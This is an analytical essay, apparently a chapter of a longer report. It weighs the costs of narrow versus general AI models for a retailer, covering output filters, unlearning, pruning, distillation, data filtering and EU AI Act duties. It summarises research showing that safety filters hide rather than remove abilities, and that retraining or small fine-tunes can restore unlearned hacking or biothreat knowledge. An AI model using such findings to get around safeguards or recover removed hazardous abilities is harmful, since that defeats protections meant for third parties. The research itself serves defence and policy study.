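Developers can use filters to sell the same model in different forms. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* calls them the same model with different levels of safeguards, and their weights are identical. Mythos 5.1 is for professionals in cybersecurity and the life sciences, whose legitimate work Fable's safeguards would often interrupt. Anthropic had split the previous version the same way in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

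Fable's cybersecurity filter works in two stages. A simple detector reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything related to hacking. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block. On most of Anthropic's services, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. (*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) explores whether a model's internal activity could also reveal ordinary off-topic requests.)

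The filter hides a great deal of ability. Mythos 5.1 produced a working attack in 245 of 250 attempts against an old version of the Firefox browser with some of its defences removed. Fable 5.1 has the same weights, but Anthropic says it performs nearly identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks because the filter triggered consistently in all the cybersecurity tests. An independent study of the previous version, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), found that Fable 5 refused all 117 runs of a test of attacking skills but earned 88.4% of the points on a test of defensive work.

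The filter also stops legitimate work. Anthropic says it accepts blocking some harmless requests to widen the safety margin. It claims that the cybersecurity filter will interrupt programmers about 60% less often than with Fable 5, and that the biology filter now triggers 85% less often on harmless medical and elementary biology questions. Anthropic doesn't give the earlier rates on the same page. Tom's Guide's *Claude Fable 5 is here* reports the company's earlier statement that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without any redirection, so the filter may have redirected up to one in 20, rightly or wrongly.

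A developer can withhold a skill by putting a filter in front of a model, which avoids the expense of training a second one. Anthropic has done this only for dangerous skills, though, so a shop that rents Fable 5.1 still gets a model that will do a customer's programming homework. A version limited to parcels would need a filter that blocks every other subject, a far broader category than hacking, and few shops would pay for it.

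The redirection is easier to copy. When Fable's filter wrongly flags a request, the user usually still gets an answer, though from a weaker model. The retailer with 2,000 false alarms a day could do the same by sending flagged messages to a cheap model that has no tools and can only choose among prepared replies. A customer whose oddly worded question about a parcel was flagged would probably still find out where it was.

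## Can unneeded capability be removed from a model?

Fable 5.1's hacking skill is still in its weights, so anyone who gets past the filter can use it. Deleting the skill would be safer. Researchers have tried several ways to do this, and in small models the best of them work fairly well for a single subject, such as virology. Our shop would instead want to delete almost everything except the model's skill with parcels, and there is far less research on that.

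### Why abilities are hard to cut out

Training a language model adjusts the same weights for many subjects, so its knowledge of chemistry isn't stored separately from its knowledge of Polish. A single internal component often takes part in unrelated tasks, and deleting the components that matter for one ability can therefore damage others.

*SCALPEL* (2026) describes a method that makes a small edit to a model's weights to remove one ability at a time. It tests the method on 24 tasks, using a version of Llama with 1 billion weights. An edit against translation lowered translation accuracy from 82.5% to 57.5% and hardly affected how well the model predicted ordinary text. An edit against language generation lowered accuracy on that task from 100% to 77.8%, but raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 11 to 51. That edit damaged much more than its target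 because nearly everything a language model does involves generating language.

An ability can also disappear from a model's answers without leaving its weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both models on some Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned Korean much faster, because its weights had kept a good deal of it. Researchers now routinely test for removal by retraining the model a little and seeing how quickly the ability returns.

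### Fine-tuning on one task

Most specialised language models are fine-tuned general models. If our shop fine-tunes a model on questions about parcels, the training rewards only better answers about parcels. The model may get worse at chemistry, but only as a side effect.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 conclusion by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. Fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little more training brings those abilities back. With a LoRA adapter, such as the one Godoy trained for extraction, switching the adapter off restores the original model.

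The shop would have to test how much chemistry its model still shows, because that depends on the training examples and how long the training lasts. A low score wouldn't prove that the chemistry was gone, for the same reason that a model's failure to respond in Korean didn't prove that its Korean was gone in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

### Distillation

Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, can avoid passing on the teacher's hidden abilities if the student starts from random weights. Such a student learns only from those outputs, so if they never include Korean, it has no Korean to learn from, even if the teacher can produce it.

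Lee and colleagues trained a model to suppress an unwanted ability, then distilled it into a fresh model of the same size. The new model kept the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted one far more slowly than the first model did. In some tests it was almost as slow as a model that had never seen the material.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the teacher's weights and repairing them by distillation. If θ stands for the teacher's weights and N for random numbers, the damaged model starts from:

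(1 − α)θ + αβN

α sets how much of the original to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. A higher α removes the ability more thoroughly but makes the repair longer. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computation. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, it also lowered scores on the general exam MMLU by about 5%. Lee and colleagues suspect the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

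A company that distils a model to save money usually has no reason to suppress any of its capabilities first. A student model trained by a general teacher on general text will pick up general abilities. Many students also start as pretrained models, because that tends to give better results, so they already have broad abilities before distillation begins.

### Pruning

Pruning deletes parts of a model that a task doesn't seem to need. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B into a model for Python code alone. For each neuron (a small internal unit), they estimated how much worse the model would predict Python without it. They then deleted the neurons that mattered least and trained what was left on more Python.

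Predictions got much worse after the deletions, but the extra training repaired them, even in a version that had lost 80% of the neurons in the pruned layers. For a given model size and amount of data, pruning followed by extra training worked better than distilling a small model or training one from scratch. A deployer who wants a small Python model and already has a general one should therefore probably start by pruning it.

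However, deleting neurons at random worked about as well once the model had trained on more Python. If the model had separate neurons for Python and for everything else, selecting neurons by score should have worked better than selecting them at random. The result suggests that Python skill is spread widely through the network, or at least that this scoring method can't identify the neurons responsible for it.

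Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test what their pruned models could still do outside Python. Their experiments on much smaller networks, trained on artificial puzzles, suggest that whether other skills can be recovered after pruning could depend on how the network was trained beforehand. After they pruned a network as much as they could while keeping its skill at one puzzle, a little training often brought back some skill at another. When they first trained the network with a penalty that pushed unneeded connections towards zero, the other skill didn't come back. The penalty may not work as cleanly on a language model, whose skills are far more numerous and overlap more.

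### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose specified knowledge. One standard method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern on text about the unwanted subject, while trying to keep that activity unchanged on other text.

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested several unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B. They made the model unlearn a set of facts about hacking, retrained it on 80% of them, and tested it on the other 20%. The two sets of facts had little in common, so any rise in the test score after retraining would mostly be due to the model recovering old knowledge. The questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%.

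| Version of the model | Hacking questions | Hacking questions after retraining | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6% | not applicable | 65.1% |
| After RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| After the best new combination | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

RMU lowered the model's hacking score almost to the level of guessing, but retraining restored about 90% of the loss. RMU also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12 points. With the best combination of techniques, which includes one from Xiao and colleagues, the model lost almost no general knowledge, and retraining restored only 18% of the lost hacking score.

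Their explanation concerns where the changes happen. A model's internal activity varies a great deal along a few directions that many texts share, and only slightly along thousands of others. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the shared directions, and almost any related text pushes them back. They estimate the share of a change that retraining reverses as:

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

In this formula, σ² is how much the activity varies along a direction, T is the number of retraining steps, and c is a constant. If retraining reverses 95% of the change along a major direction, it reverses about 3% of the change along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Xiao and colleagues' technique therefore concentrates the unlearning in the minor directions. They tested it against retraining but not against clever prompts.

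Other recent results are less encouraging. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports a case in which fine-tuning a model unlearned with RMU on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. *BLADE* (2026) presents a new method that did very well in tests of forgetting facts about invented people, but became less effective when the model was trained on those facts again. Some of that loss may be because the model learned the facts anew from the retraining data.

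The shop's customers can't retrain a model through a chat box, so these attacks matter most for open-weight models. But the ten unrelated examples show that the shop could undo the protection by accident. If it downloaded a model that had unlearned something dangerous and fine-tuned it on data about parcels, the dangerous knowledge might come back.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by keeping the material out of training. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing text related to biological weapons. Their strict filter dropped every document with two or more terms from a list of suspect terms, removing about 8% of the documents in the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents during the last phase of training.

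Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. It took 80 H100s about a day and a half, which would cost roughly $11,500 at Runpod's October price. The filtered models showed no loss of performance in unrelated subjects. They also withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of biothreat text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood.

The filtered models did well, though, when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Filtering removes facts but not the ability to read and use them, so an attacker can supply the missing facts by pasting in a paper, and an assistant with web search can look them up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer selling access to a closed model could make use of this by giving only trusted customers a database of sensitive material.

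In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. If an article about farming mentions salmonella once, their method hides the medical words and keeps the rest. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

The best version of this method left the largest model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about a 30th of the computation. Both effects grew with model size. The token filter slightly reduced ability in biology, which is closely related to medicine, and had no visible effect on less related subjects.

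A model without medical knowledge may still answer medical questions. One of the filtered models produced the sentence "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". For a deployer, a confident wrong answer could be worse than a correct answer to a question outside the product's purpose. The remedy is to train the model to refuse such questions as well. Rathi and Radford found that, after the same refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions.

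Developers of leading models filter their training data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues list several that mention doing so, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, but found that none gave precise details of what it removed or how well the filtering worked. Rathi works at Anthropic, so the company is clearly interested, but his largest model is tiny compared with the ones it sells.

### When the labels are wrong

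Because labels are imperfect, a filter that catches nearly all dangerous text also discards useful text, and loosening it lets dangerous text through. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier could catch 98% of hazardous biology text only by flagging more harmless text than hazardous text.

Shilov and colleagues kept the unwanted text in training but confined what the model learned from it to a small part of the network reserved for one subject. Text that a classifier had labelled as being on that subject could change only this part, and the rest of the network learned to work without the reserved part. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. Unlabelled text on the subject also tended to change mainly these weights, so the method tolerated missed labels better than filtering did.

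The researchers tested this method on a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. The method slowed the learning of everything else by 6%. The resulting model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match an ordinary model's ability in the subject, compared with 13 million for a model that had unlearned biology through RMU. A model trained on strictly filtered data also needed 92 million, but the filter had removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well.

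*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its model has a shared core and a small detachable module for each sensitive subject. One version, with 800 million weights, had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A host could give a hospital the virology module and give our shop only the core. Removing a module worked about as well as never training on its subject. In tests on models of up to 5 billion weights, the performance gap between removed and retained subjects widened as models grew.

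Every method of removal is limited because the skills needed for different topics overlap, as an earlier test on children's stories shows. A model that had never trained on stories about deadlines predicted them as well as an ordinary model does after 65% of its training, because other stories had taught it most of what it needed. Similarly, a model that can follow a complaint about a late parcel will have much of what it needs to follow a complaint about anything else.

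In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) tried to restrict a model differently for each customer while using one set of weights. They adapted a model with 1.7 billion weights so that they could turn down different parts of it for each customer. They chose the settings using half of their test questions, and on the other half the intended loss of ability was at most half as large. Combining two or more settings that were harmless alone could also damage wanted abilities and fluency, which is discouraging for a shop that would need to switch off hundreds of subjects.

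### Keeping one ability and removing the rest

Nearly all these experiments remove one or a few subjects from a model that stays general. That is the right aim for a developer worried about weapons, but it does little for our shop, because a model without virology knowledge can still write a customer's programming homework.

No complete list of a model's abilities exists, so an engineer who wants to keep only one has to specify what to keep and hope that everything else goes. A model trained only on text about the task, which is the obvious method, may not learn the task. Michaud and colleagues showed how this can happen by training networks on puzzles. In the hard puzzle, a network had to determine whether the number of 1s in 16 particular positions was odd or even. Each of four easier puzzles required the same for four of those positions. Of 40 networks trained on all five puzzles, 27 learned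 the hard one, but none of the 40 trained on the hard one alone did, even after two billion examples.

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzle is artificial. Some narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, don't need broad training on web text. But a shop's AI assistant has to understand ordinary language, which would be hard to learn from questions about parcels alone.

Whether a strong narrow language model is possible may depend on what general ability consists of. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. A model may be a large collection of separate skills, in which case an engineer should in principle be able to move the needed ones into a smaller network. Or its skills may all come from one general way of solving problems, in which case a narrow model as good as a general one may be very hard to make. The random pruning result doesn't show which is correct, because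 separate skills could still be spread across the same neurons.

### What removal does to the cost

Removing a few subjects hardly affects the economics of a shared model. The next table applies the published percentages to the hypothetical $100m training run from earlier. The percentages all come from models far smaller than one that would cost $100m to train, so the dollar amounts are only a rough guide.

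| Method | Extra computing cost |
|---|---|
| Filter the training data (O'Brien and colleagues) | under $1m |
| Confine one subject and delete it (Shilov and colleagues) | about $6m |
| Suppress an ability, then distil (Lee and colleagues) | $60m to $80m |
| Train five differently filtered models | about $400m |
| Train one model with detachable modules (Roland and colleagues) | close to zero |

Filtering should be an even smaller share of the cost of training a large model, because a classifier uses the same compute to read a document whatever the size of the model that will train on it. The developer pays for filtering once, and every customer can then use the filtered model, so the host can still fill its batches with requests from all of them. Detachable modules could also keep much of the saving from shared batches, since customers with different modules would share the core.

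Cutting a model down for parcels loses the saving from sharing it with other customers. Only shops with the same needs could use it, and if our shop were the only customer, it would again be paying for a mostly idle processor. Pruning makes the model smaller, so a host could fit several such models on one processor, but it couldn't process requests for different models in the same batch.

Commercial services already restrict what customers can do with a model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.1, but the model itself may still have the abilities that customers can't use. xAI sells Grok Code Fast 1 for programming, and other companies sell services for reading documents. Buyers can learn from those descriptions what a product is good at, but not what its model can't do. A buyer who wants a model limited to one task would have to ask the seller how it removed the other abilities, and ask for test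 results on unrelated subjects.

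## Who pays for the risk that surplus capability creates?

A firm that replaces a general model with a narrower one pays the whole cost of the change, but some of the benefit may go to people outside the firm. Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. The usual example is a factory that saves money by releasing smoke, which its neighbours breathe.

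Only part of the risk from surplus capability is an externality. If a customer uses a shop's AI assistant to write his homework, the shop pays for the tokens and is embarrassed if he posts a screenshot. The shop chose the model, so it can weigh both risks against the model's convenience. The developer likewise chose to sell its models, and it may lose business if a scandal damages trust in them.

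Other people can be harmed without having any say in which model the shop rents. An attacker might use the assistant to write a fraudulent letter to a pensioner, or a program that breaks into another company's computers. A child who hears something unsuitable from a toy is in a similar position, because the parents chose the toy but may not know which model it runs on.

### When replacement pays for everyone except the firm

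Suppose a firm could replace its general model with a specialised one for $60,000 a year. All the amounts in this table are invented.

| Yearly amount | Counting only the firm | Counting everyone | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees saved | $20,000 | $20,000 | Yes, from price lists and bills |
| Firm's own expected losses avoided | $10,000 | $10,000 | Only guesses by individual experts |
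| Other people's expected losses avoided | not counted | $50,000 | Apparently not |
| Total benefit | $30,000 | $80,000 | |
| Cost of replacement | $60,000 | $60,000 | Partly, from computing prices but not staff time |
| Net result | −$30,000 | +$20,000 | |

The firm keeps the general model because replacing it would cost the firm $30,000 a year. Counting other people's losses as well, replacement would bring a net gain of $20,000 a year. The firm itself would gain from replacing the model only if it had to pay for more than $30,000, or 60%, of those other losses.

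The $60,000 is plausible for a small firm, since the ten weeks of staff time in the earlier example cost $34,600 and renting one H100 for a year at Runpod's price costs about $35,000. The $50,000 is much harder to defend. For example, investigators of the Nx attack counted the stolen secrets but not the victims' losses. Without a figure for outsiders' losses, nobody can say how often firms keep general models that society would be better off without.

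The calculation also counts the whole $20,000 in fees as a saving to society. If half of it is the developer's profit, the firm gains that $10,000 only because the developer loses it. The total benefit is then $70,000, which still exceeds the cost.

A cheaper safeguard could change the answer. Suppose tighter permissions cost $5,000 a year and prevent 80% of both kinds of loss. The firm would adopt them without outside pressure, because they save it $8,000. Replacing the model would then bring everyone combined only $32,000 in further benefits, so it would no longer be worth $60,000.

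### What diverted requests cost the deployer

*AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) reports what analysts and consultants told the magazine CIO about customers who use company chatbots for free AI. Nik Kale, a member of the Coalition for Secure AI, estimated that a normal support exchange uses 200 to 300 tokens and a request for a short Python program uses more than 2,000. He concluded that a request unrelated to support costs roughly ten times as much as a normal one.

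At our shop the ratio would be smaller, because every request includes the system prompt and order details. Suppose a normal request has 800 input tokens and 200 output tokens, and a diverted one has the same input but 2,000 output tokens. On GPT-6 Astra, the normal request costs 1.8 cents and the diverted one costs 10.8 cents, six times as much. On Luna, each costs a hundredth of its Astra price.

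If 5% of the shop's 100,000 monthly requests were for free programming, they would cost $540 a month on Astra and $5.40 on Luna, or 24% of the bill on either model. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research similarly told CIO that 5% to 8% of traffic could account for a quarter or more of the spending. But the 5% is a guess, and nobody in the CIO article gives data on how many requests customers divert.

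Two of the analysts doubted that the problem is serious. Nader Henein of Gartner said most large organisations either pay a flat rate or run their own models. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asked why anyone would bother when ChatGPT has free accounts. Kale replied that free chatbots soon limit complex requests, while company chatbots have no such limits and run far more capable models.

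The article also mentions "denial of wallet" attacks, in which someone floods a pay-as-you-go service with requests to run up the bill. These could cost far more than homework requests, but they don't depend on surplus capability. An attacker who sent a million ordinary questions about parcels would cost the shop $18,000 on Astra. A limit on each customer's requests would help against this, whatever model the shop used.

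Kate Leggett of Forrester recommended small models that stick to one subject and run on private servers, but called this "the most expensive way to do it". Diverted requests alone would hardly justify this approach for our shop, since even at $540 a month they cost only $6,480 a year. The opinion piece *This problem might not need a solution* (2026) suggests that ignoring the freeloaders may be the best response. That is sensible advice if they cost $5.40 a month and the assistant can't do anything worse than write programs.

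### EU duties on the model's developer

Regulation could change a firm's calculation by making general models more expensive to use or narrow ones cheaper. Under the EU's AI Act, a model's "provider" is the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models must document them, explain their abilities and limits to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.

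These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The July 2026 amendments did not postpone the duties, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

These duties don't apply to narrow models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. But they exclude models that do only a narrow set of tasks well. One of their examples is a model that only transcribes speech, even though its training took ten times the threshold.

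The exemption benefits the developer of a narrow model but not the deployer who chooses one. Our shop doesn't have these duties when it rents a general model, so it saves no paperwork by switching to a narrow one. The developer might pass on its savings as a lower price, but documentation is probably a small part of a model's cost.

Developers of the most advanced models must also test for serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that these duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the European Commission won't exempt a model because of its safeguards. Fable 5.1's filter wouldn't exempt it, because the abilities the filter blocks still count. A developer whose model never learned such abilities could at least offer low test scores as evidence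 that the model is less capable.

### The purpose of the product

The AI Act imposes heavier duties on systems with a "high-risk" purpose, such as screening job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a seller presents a system as suitable for almost anything, high-risk uses count as part of its intended purpose unless the seller consistently limits its use or excludes those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes the excluded uses.

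A seller can therefore reduce its duties by describing its product narrowly and consistently, without using a narrower model. A shop assistant sold only for questions about orders has a narrow purpose even if it runs on Astra. The guidelines are a draft from May 2026, and even the final version wouldn't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A buyer can also change a product's purpose. Suppose our shop had bought its assistant ready-made from a software company, and a manager started using it to rank job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the amended text, the shop would replace the software company as the provider of what is now a high-risk system, with all a provider's duties. The software company would normally still have to give the shop technical documents, a list of known failures and access for testing,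 unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

This rule discourages function creep, because acting on the manager's idea now brings legal duties. It doesn't discourage buying a system that could rank applicants, as long as nobody uses it that way. It also gives every seller a reason to forbid high-risk uses in its terms, and a buyer who ignores those terms must then meet the duties without the seller's help.

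The law firm DLA Piper (2026) applies the same reasoning to tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. It argues that the user decides what such a tool is for and may therefore take on a provider's duties. The boundary between user and provider is still unclear. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems can be harder to identify. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

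Firms have until 2 December 2027 to comply with the high-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover. The amended Article 113 postponed these deadlines from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

### A ban that covers unintended abilities

From 2 December 2026, the AI Act will ban systems that generate sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers any system that can foreseeably and repeatably produce such images, even if nobody intended it to, when the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

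A clothes shop might build a virtual fitting room on a general image model. If customers could easily use it to turn a photograph of a neighbour into a nude image, the shop would have to prevent this, even though it built the tool to sell clothes. A company that merely uses someone else's system breaks the ban only if it makes such images with it.

The regulation allows several kinds of safeguard, including cleaned training data, refusal training and filters, provided they work well enough. The shop doesn't have to remove the ability from the model. The rule gives the shop a reason to prevent harm to other people, but lets it choose the cheapest adequate method. For most firms that will probably be a filter on a general model rather than a narrower model.

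### Does fine-tuning create new duties?

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a shop that fine-tunes a general model is unlikely to take on the duties of a model developer, which might otherwise make it hesitate. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original training.

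According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, if the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model. At the speed Erdil assumes, an H100 would take about 18 months to do that much computing and cost about $53,000 at Runpod's price. Fine-tuning a small model takes a few hours. Even a company that crosses the threshold has to document only its changes and the new training data.

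Removing abilities thoroughly could take enough computation to cross the threshold. At its strongest setting, Lee and colleagues' distillation method used well over a third as much computation as retraining the model. A company that used it on somebody else's model might therefore become a provider by making the model safer, though the paperwork would cost little compared with the computing.

The Act therefore gives our shop little reward and no penalty for making a narrower model. It has more influence on how the shop describes its assistant and what the shop uses it for.

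### Liability, contracts and insurance

Courts can make a firm pay for harm to others, but the best-known chatbot case concerned a wrong answer about the company's own business. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot misdescribed the refund policy. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal rejected both arguments.

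According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, this was a small-claims decision and doesn't bind American courts. But the tribunal reached it with hardly any new law, by applying ordinary principles about careless statements that people rely on. According to the same analysis, a general warning about errors may not protect a company whose official app gives confident answers about a customer's account.

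This kind of liability gives a shop good reason to make its assistant accurate about refunds. It does much less for the pensioner who received the fraudulent letter. She would have to find out which assistant wrote it and show that the shop's carelessness caused her loss, even though the fraudster could have used another chatbot. If victims recovered a fifth of their losses in the replacement example, the firm would bear an extra $10,000. That would bring its total benefit from replacing the general model to $40,000, which is still too little to make it switch.

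Liability can even be a reason to choose a general model. According to Mondaq, a chatbot can cause legal trouble without saying anything false if it fails to recognise a message that has legal consequences. For example, a bank customer might type "That transfer was not mine". American rules require a bank to investigate once it receives a valid notice of such an error, though whether a chat message counts depends on the circumstances. A narrow classifier is more likely than a general model to misclassify such a rare message.

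Contracts between developers and deployers also allocate some of the risk. The AI Act requires developers to document which uses they accept for companies that build on their models. A developer can cut off a deployer that breaks its policies, as OpenAI did with FoloToy. This threat gives deployers a strong reason to be careful, but suspending a deployer doesn't compensate a family whose child was harmed.

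Insurance premiums would mostly depend on what a firm is liable for. A firm's policy covers its own losses and what it legally owes to others, so an insurer has no reason to charge for harm that nobody can make the firm pay for. An insurer could still offer a discount for using a narrower model or tighter permissions, as some do for burglar alarms, but there seems to be no public evidence that any insurer offers such a discount for AI.
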